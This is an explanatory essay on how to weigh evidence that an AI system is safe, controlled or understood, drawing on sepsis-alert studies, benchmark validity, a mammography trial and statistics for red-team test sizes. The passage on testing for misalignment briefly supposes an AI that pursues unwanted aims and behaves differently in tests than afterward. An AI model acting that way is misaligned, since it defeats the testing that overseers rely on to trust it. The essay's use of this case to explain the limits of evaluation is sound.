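# What Evidence Shows That an AI System Is Safe, Controllable or Understood

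## Three claims and what it takes to support them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now steer cars, select military targets and help decide which patients get extra care. People who vouch for such a system tend to claim that it is safe, that humans control it, or that humans understand it. Any one of these three claims can be true of a system when the other two are false, and a test that provides strong evidence about one may be irrelevant to another. In conversation, people often confuse the claims, and someone with good grounds for one may assert the other two as well.

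A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output. An AI system is the model in use, along with the software around it and the people and procedures it works with.

### Safe

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, gives a standard engineering definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Some risk remains in every product, and how much people will tolerate depends on the context and their society's values. The guide advises against using the words "safe" and "safety" where they add no useful information, and recommends naming the specific objective instead wherever possible. For example, it recommends "protective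 helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as an assurance that nothing can go wrong.

By this definition, an AI system is safe if it is unlikely enough to cause a stated harm in a stated use over a stated period.

### Under meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human action after launch. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis. The paper starts from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own, and it counts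 the machine as part of that process. This yields two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would change appropriately if either were different. If an officer intends to attack only when no children are near the target, the weapon must hold fire when children are there, and its behaviour must also change if the officer's reasons do. The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. For a self-driving car, they are mostly the traffic rules that public authorities set, and a driver's own interpretation of those rules may not count.

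*Tracing* requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to meet two conditions. They must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what its use may cause, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The two groups have the necessary knowledge between them, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both conditions.

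*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not one commands any particular AI system. That definition suits questions about whole societies. The 2018 account fits a claim about one system better, because it sets conditions on both the system and the people around it. But any account needs the 2026 paper's point that control comes in levels and that one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it, so the claim that humans control a system leaves open which humans do.

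### Understood

People understand a system when they can say why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it will do after someone changes its inputs or its internals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a well-known case, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures without error. In the training photographs most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the program had picked up on the snow. Anyone who knows this can predict something that the program's record would never suggest, namely that it will label a husky in snow a wolf. (The program also fails the tracking condition. It gave its users the answers they wanted by following the wrong property.)

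Tracing requires some understanding, so the claims about control and understanding partly overlap. A commander who can answer for a weapon must know its range, its accuracy and the conditions in which it goes wrong. The commander might learn these limits from trials without ever finding out why a particular pattern of pixels makes the weapon fire.

### How the claims come apart

A program that plays the board game Go may use a neural network so large that nobody can explain why it prefers one move to another. If the harm in question is injury to people and the program is used only to play Go on a screen, it is still safe, because a bad move can only lose a game.

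A computer worm, a small program that copies itself from machine to machine, can be the opposite case. Its author can read every line and predict what it will do on the next machine. But if the author built in no way to recall it, nobody can stop the copies after release, even if the author wants to.

A system can be under human control and still be unsafe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones, and the commander is clearly responsible for the result, so both conditions for control are met. The weapon still endangers the people near the target as much as the commander intends.

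### Evidence as a ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the system is safe})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the system is not safe})}$$

A reviewer updates a belief by multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 1. The system then passes a test that 90 percent of safe systems pass and 30 percent of unsafe ones pass. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, and the reviewer should now think the system is 75 percent likely to be safe. A more sceptical reviewer who started at 1 to 9 ends at 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The evidence is equally strong for both reviewers, but the second should still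 think the system is probably unsafe.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the observation looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack that draws harmful output from safe and unsafe models alike, nine times in ten. If the attack fails on some occasion, the tester has learned nothing about which kind of model was on the receiving end. (Kaur writes the ratio the other way up, with elevated risk over acceptable risk, so that evidence of safety comes out below 1.)

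The hard part of calculating the odds that an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not want, is getting the inputs right. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example that starts with even odds of misalignment. It assumes that a misaligned AI has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving on any given task, independently each time. A thousand tests without misbehaviour then bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption, which rules out an AI that behaves differently in tests than it does afterwards.

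Not everyone accepts the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* lists the classical statistics of Ronald Fisher and of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson among the schools that reject it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who formulated the principle behind the ratio, came to doubt that a given value means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that proper calibration can solve this problem.

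Likelihood ratios are also hard to use in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewers found it worthwhile to think in terms of likelihood ratios, but reported no figures in their main text because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent. Two independent tests with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9, while running the same test twice may give little more than 3. Despite all these objections, one can always ask how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false, and a rough answer is often enough to show that the result was weak evidence.

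The wolf program shows how the comparison guides the choice of test. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. White-box testing also inspects the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the signals that pass between its parts. On a thousand more photographs of the kind the program learned from, a true wolf detector and a snow detector will both score close to perfectly, so the ratio is about 1 and a thousand photographs are no better than ten. A single photograph of a husky in snow can distinguish the two, and that is still a black-box test. White-box testing is useful when nobody has thought of the husky in snow. An inspector who finds that the output depends on signals from the background can work out which photograph to try.

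### Harm, use and period

If someone says only that a chatbot is safe, that isn't enough to work out how likely a thousand test conversations are to pass without incident. The speaker hasn't said which events count as incidents, whether the users are schoolchildren or chemists, or how many conversations the claim covers. Without those details, the claim gives no probability to any observation, so the ratio can't be calculated.

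A safety claim needs to state the harm, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than a set amount. A car might meet the first requirement on every trip and break the second on many, so a log of correct turns is poor evidence of whether it endangers other road users.

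The use matters just as much. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill does more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). Evidence from one use can also mislead badly in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already proved itself in a military tanker aircraft. But the subsystem differed in the airliner in ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents grounded the fleet for well over a year, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026).

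General-purpose models make this difficult because their makers release them for no particular use. Khlaaf concludes that nobody can tractably evaluate the risk of such a model until someone defines the conditions in which it will operate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and reject the assumption, which they find throughout the field, that safety is a property of the model. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the two approaches. Traditional engineers assess a system where people will use it, while researchers on the most advanced models ask what a model could do anywhere, such as explain how to make a bomb. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because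 even a claim like "This model will not give bomb-making instructions to any user" states a use. That use is very broad, which makes the claim hard to support.

Aviation has the clearest model for specifying the period. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, engineers measure this by dividing the number of failures they expect over the entire operating life of all airplanes of a type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Whether a failure rate is acceptable can depend on the total hours of use. If a driving system causes a serious injury once in a million hours on average, one car driven for 10,000 hours has about a 1 percent chance of causing one. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for as long, would cause about 1,000 serious injuries.

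### Four shortcuts

Direct evidence on a claim is often expensive or slow to arrive, so people measure something else in its place, called a proxy. Kaur borrows a rule from medicine that a proxy must predict the outcome that matters, in the population that matters. Kroll and colleagues describe a proxy that failed to meet this rule. A model for allocating care to high-risk patients used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were.

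Many loose arguments about AI rest on a proxy that nobody has checked in this way. The most familiar is that a model is safe because it scores well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a new language model is considered safe because it equals or beats widely used ones on safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule). The argument does not specify a harm, use or period. Scores also describe only the model, and Kroll and colleagues stress that the way components and people interact can cause accidents even when every component works as specified. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adds that reliability is not necessary for safety, which makes sense if something else in the system catches the errors.

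The claim *a person is present, so it is controlled* does not meet the conditions set out above. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present, but may have neither the information nor the options to do anything else. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human who acts as a gate, without whom the system produces no decision, from one who acts as a switch and can redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself. In either role, a person also needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene in order to oversee the system effectively.

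The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody controls a system because it acts too fast. Liu and Xu come close to this when they write that autonomous systems outpace human reactions and so make direct supervision impossible. That is true of direct supervision, but Baum and Laux point to automatic emergency braking, which no driver could correct in the moment. If people can set the trigger distance and sensitivity beforehand, and revise them after seeing how the brakes behave, they have shaped what the car does in the half-second when they cannot act. Whether that amounts to meaningful control depends on tracking and tracing, neither of which can be judged from the system's speed.

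The last claim is that a system is understood because its output can be explained. An explanation may sound right without being faithful, which means describing what actually produced the output. Someone could explain the wolf program's answers by pointing to the muzzle and the ears, and every photograph in the original collection would seem to fit. Anyone who believed this explanation would wrongly expect the program to recognise a husky standing in snow.

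## Accuracy and benchmark scores

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out cases, which they keep back from training so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. If the model gets 950 out of 1,000 randomly drawn held-out cases right, its accuracy on further cases from the same source is very likely between about 93.5 and 96.5 percent. This range applies only to the model's average accuracy on cases like the ones in the test.

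A model can have high average accuracy and still work badly for one group of people. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is 92 percent accurate overall but 74 percent accurate in one subgroup. If that subgroup is a tenth of the patients, the tool is right for 94 percent of the other patients.

Even a model with no such weak spot can score well and still be unsafe. The cases it is used on may differ from the test cases (distribution shift). Some errors may do far more damage than others. The model may reach right answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, or the test may measure something other than what its name suggests. A warning system that hundreds of US hospitals installed had all of these problems.

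### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula fitted to records from three health care organisations.

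Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{sepsis}} > \text{score}_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

A model that ranks every sepsis patient above every patient without sepsis has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

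*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and only 843 of these involved sepsis.

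The alert had a likelihood ratio of about 2, meaning it was about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without. An alert changed the odds of sepsis from 14 to 1 against to about 7 to 1 against, so roughly 12 percent of alerts were correct.

A program that never raised an alert would have been more accurate than the Epic model. It would have been right about the 93 percent of stays without sepsis, whereas the Epic model was right about 80 percent of all stays. Nobody would install such a program, because a missed case can kill, while a false alert takes some staff time. By these figures, the Epic model is better than having no alerts if missing one case is worse than about seven false alerts, which it surely is. But that calculation also credits the model for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not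 received antibiotics in time, so there were about 37 other alerts for each one that might have sped up a late treatment. Staff who face that many alerts tend to stop reading them. At one large health system, according to Mirugwe, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023.

Epic's figures were correct by its own definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, but its buyers wanted warning of the cases clinicians would miss.

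Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding scores from later in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
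| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians were testing or treating for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5 percent of all the patients had sepsis, so patients flagged by the alerts in the last row were about as likely to have it as patients overall. Some of the fall may reflect how little the record contains early in a stay. But removing the blood culture, which doctors order when they suspect a serious infection, lowered performance more than removing any other individual test or treatment. With only the scores from before that order, the AUC was 0.53.

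An Epic spokesperson replied in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and had published on its benefits to patients. That could be true, since an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still get a nurse to act sooner. But AUC does not measure patient outcomes, so no AUC score could confirm or refute the claim.

The hospital population also changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent, and Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were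 sicker. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though there were a third fewer patients, and tests on patients from 2018 could not have predicted that workload.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

The Epic model relied at least partly on signs that a doctor was worried. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but is not what makes the answer right. The wolf program's use of snow is another example. Mirugwe describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024 on models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. The models could also predict a patient's race, sex and age from the image, and they used these as shortcuts. These traits correlated with disease closely enough in the training hospitals for the shortcuts to work, but the correlation may not hold in another hospital.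 Testing on held-out cases from the original hospitals is unlikely to reveal the problem.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes a related problem. The training data and test score together may not determine which model training produces. In one experiment, the researchers trained several copies of a network to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies scored about equally well on held-out photographs from familiar cameras, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The held-out scores would not have helped a developer choose the best copy for the new camera.

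Mirugwe reports that a retinal screening algorithm did worse in public clinics in northern India than in validation, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures than those used for validation. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it caught, fell from 87 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, fell as low as 14 percent, so at worst it flagged about six of every seven healthy people.

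A test at a hospital that supplied no training data is therefore better evidence than a larger test at one that did. But one such hospital may not be enough, because outside validations of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### What a benchmark measures

A patient either had sepsis or didn't, even if hospitals disagree about the definition. But benchmarks for language models are often named after qualities, such as "reasoning" or "truthfulness", that have no direct measure. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests, and they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure.

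*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of what it is meant to measure, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects. School arithmetic problems might look like a fair test of mathematical reasoning but leave out proofs. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of something else. Bean and colleagues think these checks have become more urgent because models now score near the maximum on many narrow benchmarks, and researchers have moved on to testing general abilities that are harder to define.

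Many safety benchmarks have weak discriminant validity, meaning that they don't clearly measure something separate from general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on general tests into a single capabilities score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, including those for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to a fixed set of hostile inputs. The correlation was fairly low for bias, for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The correlation was negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so more capable models tended to score as less safe on these benchmarks.

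The title refers to the risk that a company will present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Suppose a developer trains a larger model, does no safety work, and reports a better score for truthfulness. The model may really make fewer false statements, and in a medical setting that could prevent some harm. But the score does not show that the developer's safety methods worked, or that the model has improved on risks that grow with capability.

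*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends putting numbers on these checks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the correlations should be weaker with benchmarks for different abilities. The simplest mathematical tool for this is a latent factor model, which treats each score as partly due to an ability that nobody can observe directly. In its basic form, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

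$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including chance and the quirks of that benchmark. If $f$ is general capability and it accounts for nearly all the variation in a safety benchmark, then a buyer who already knows a model's general capability learns little from its safety score. But finding that several benchmarks share a factor doesn't establish what the factor represents. Scores on a set of safety tests could be correlated because the tests all reward the same evasive style of answer.

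### When a new model matches the old one

Someone who accepts that benchmarks are imperfect might still use them to compare models, arguing that a new model is safe if it scores at least as well as an old one that was safe. US medical regulation relies heavily on a similar comparison. Under a procedure called 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mirugwe reports that 96.4 percent of AI medical devices in the United States went through this procedure without evidence from clinical trials.

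The argument that a new system is "no worse than before" is only as strong as the evidence about the old system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that the baseline for many AI systems is a human or automated process that nobody formally certified. In that case, the argument is about relative risk, and someone still has to find out how large the original risk was.

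Two models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. If each gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, they might fail on the same 50 cases or on two separate sets. If staff have learned where the old model goes wrong, a new model with the same score may make mistakes they don't expect. Developers can easily check for this by comparing the models' results case by case.

For general-purpose models, the same refusal rate can also carry a greater risk when the model is more capable. For example, an old model and a new one might both refuse 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. If the old model writes code that doesn't run and the new one is a much better programmer, an attacker gets working code only when the new model fails to refuse.

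Small losses can add up across versions. No test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so a developer has to decide how many more errors a new model can make and still count as a match. If the limit is 20 percent more than the previous version, five successive versions could each pass even though the fifth makes about two and a half times as many errors as the original. Comparing every version with the same baseline prevents this.

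There is a much better comparison between Epic's second sepsis model and its predecessor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new model raised the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. Across the four systems, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

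This is good evidence that the second model is better than the first, and that it no longer depends mainly on the doctors' suspicions. It isn't yet evidence that patients do better, and the study was not designed to measure deaths. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of alerts were still false. The right threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first model.

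### Simulated cases and a trial with patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, and debate possible diagnoses before settling on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

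The gap is far too large to be luck, and the format is harder to game than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask. This is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can find the diagnosis in a written case more often than a generalist can. But specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and the comparison did not include them, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Simulated patients also cannot be harmed by an unnecessary biopsy or fail to mention an important symptom. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has announced a study at a Boston hospital.

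A model's high score doesn't guarantee that doctors who use it will do as well. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an earlier trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The model alone had a median score of 92 percent. The physicians who could use it scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what doctors could achieve with current systems.

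MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden, tested radiologists and AI working together on patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's X-rays and helped them spot suspicious areas.

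According to Sánchez, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the support reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused any trouble, and a system could find more of these while missing dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

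The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. If AI support really raised the rate by 20 percent or more, fewer than one trial in 40 would produce a result this favourable. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1.

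MASAI thus supports the claim that radiologists working with this AI system in the Swedish programme do not miss substantially more of the cancers that surface within about two years. This claim has a stated harm, use and period, and a health service could reasonably act on it. The trial did not measure deaths or how many women received treatment for harmless tumours, and it covered one AI system in one country. It still provides much better evidence of safety than the MAI-DxO study, even though the difference between the groups was far smaller in MASAI.

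### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy can be enough to show that a system is safe, without a large trial, when the only harm is a wrong answer, all wrong answers do similar damage, and the test cases are a fair sample of the cases it will handle. The measured error rate must also be well below the rate people will tolerate. For rare harms, showing this takes many more cases than most tests contain. Software that sorts a museum's old postcards by decade easily meets these conditions, since a curator can refile the cards if it gets one in twenty wrong.

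For some medical systems, accuracy comes close to measuring safety. Sánchez describes a trial of a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 patients, it caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease, which met targets the researchers had set with the FDA's requirements in mind. The program only decides who should see a specialist, so its accuracy in the clinic is nearly the same thing as its safety there. Someone still has to judge whether missing about one case in eight is tolerable. It may be, because many of these people would otherwise have had no screening at all. The figures from northern India are a reason to repeat the measurement wherever the cameras or patients are different.

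Claims about human control also depend partly on accuracy figures. Michigan could and did switch off Epic's alerts. But doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, and Sánchez points out that this gave them no way to judge the model's performance across the hospital. Until someone added up the missed cases, the doctors could not have known the system's limits, as the tracing condition requires.

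A bad score is often more informative than a good one. Kamran and colleagues showed without a trial of patient outcomes that Epic's first model could not give Michigan's doctors an early warning. If a system's benefit depends on telling two groups of patients apart and it cannot do so where people use it, it cannot provide that benefit, whatever its other strengths.

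## Safety tests that find no failures

The best possible result in a safety test is usually zero failures, where a failure might be a harmful answer, a crash or a leaked password. That result is stronger evidence of safety if the system had many chances to fail and the test would have caught a failure.

### The rule of three

Surgeons faced this problem when endoscopic surgery boomed and some reported long series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that the statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If none of $n$ patients has a complication, the complication rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

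The derivation takes three lines, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) sets it out. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would still turn up one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

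The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for something harmful. If a model gives no harmful answers, its failure rate is below 0.57 percent. At a million such prompts a day, that still allows about 5,700 failures.

The 0.57 percent is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits out of caution can cause errors in later calculations. For example, if one model has passed 500 prompts and another has passed 5,000, the first has a limit ten times higher. Someone who read the limits as failure rates would think the first model was ten times more dangerous, when the limits differ only because it was tested less.

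The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. (These were mostly ordinary messages. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.)

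### Common harms and rare ones

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but a reviewer also needs to know how far a clean result should shift the odds. Kaur works this out for two possibilities. Either the model fails at some unacceptable rate $p$, or it fails half as often, which would be acceptable. With the safe case on top, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n \approx e^{np/2}$$

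For 520 prompts the ratio is 13.7 if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, and only 1.3 if it is 1 in 1,000. When failures are rare, an unsafe model will probably pass too. To find the number of prompts that gives a ratio of $K$, solve for $n$:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln K}{\ln\left[(1-p/2)/(1-p)\right]} \approx \frac{2 \ln K}{p}$$

So a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures are these:

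| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds that the model is safe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model failing at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiplies the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiplies the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

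The second row is the rule of three turned round.

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for the first column. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for every row in that column except the last. Safety benchmarks are clearly useful for harms this common, and Kaur wrote the paper partly to dispute the view that they are close to worthless. A developer who runs 458 independent prompts without a failure has multiplied the odds by ten, which is more than most developers try to claim in their safety reports.

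The same suites are far too small to reliably detect rare harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts would pass a test of 2,100 prompts 81 percent of the time. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum, and a clean result on that many can't double the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has good figures on how often models give real help with harms such as building a biological weapon, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare. If one is, a bigger benchmark won't be enough, and the developer will need another kind of evidence.

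The ratio needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is safe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, should want a ratio of at least 100.

Kaur compares a failure rate of $p$ with an acceptable rate of half of $p$. If the acceptable model never failed, the test would need only about half as many prompts, but that reduction hardly matters when the shortfall is a factor of 20 or 200.

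Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. If the failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23 percent.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

People often assume that a single failure counts for more than any number of passes. Kaur's formulas show that this depends on the rate in question. For a test of 520 prompts, they imply the following changes in the odds that the model has the lower, acceptable rate:

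| Unacceptable rate | Odds after no failures | Odds after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 13.7 | × 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | × 3.7 | × 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | × 1.30 | × 0.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | × 1.03 | × 0.51 |
| 1 in 100,000 | × 1.00 | × 0.50 |

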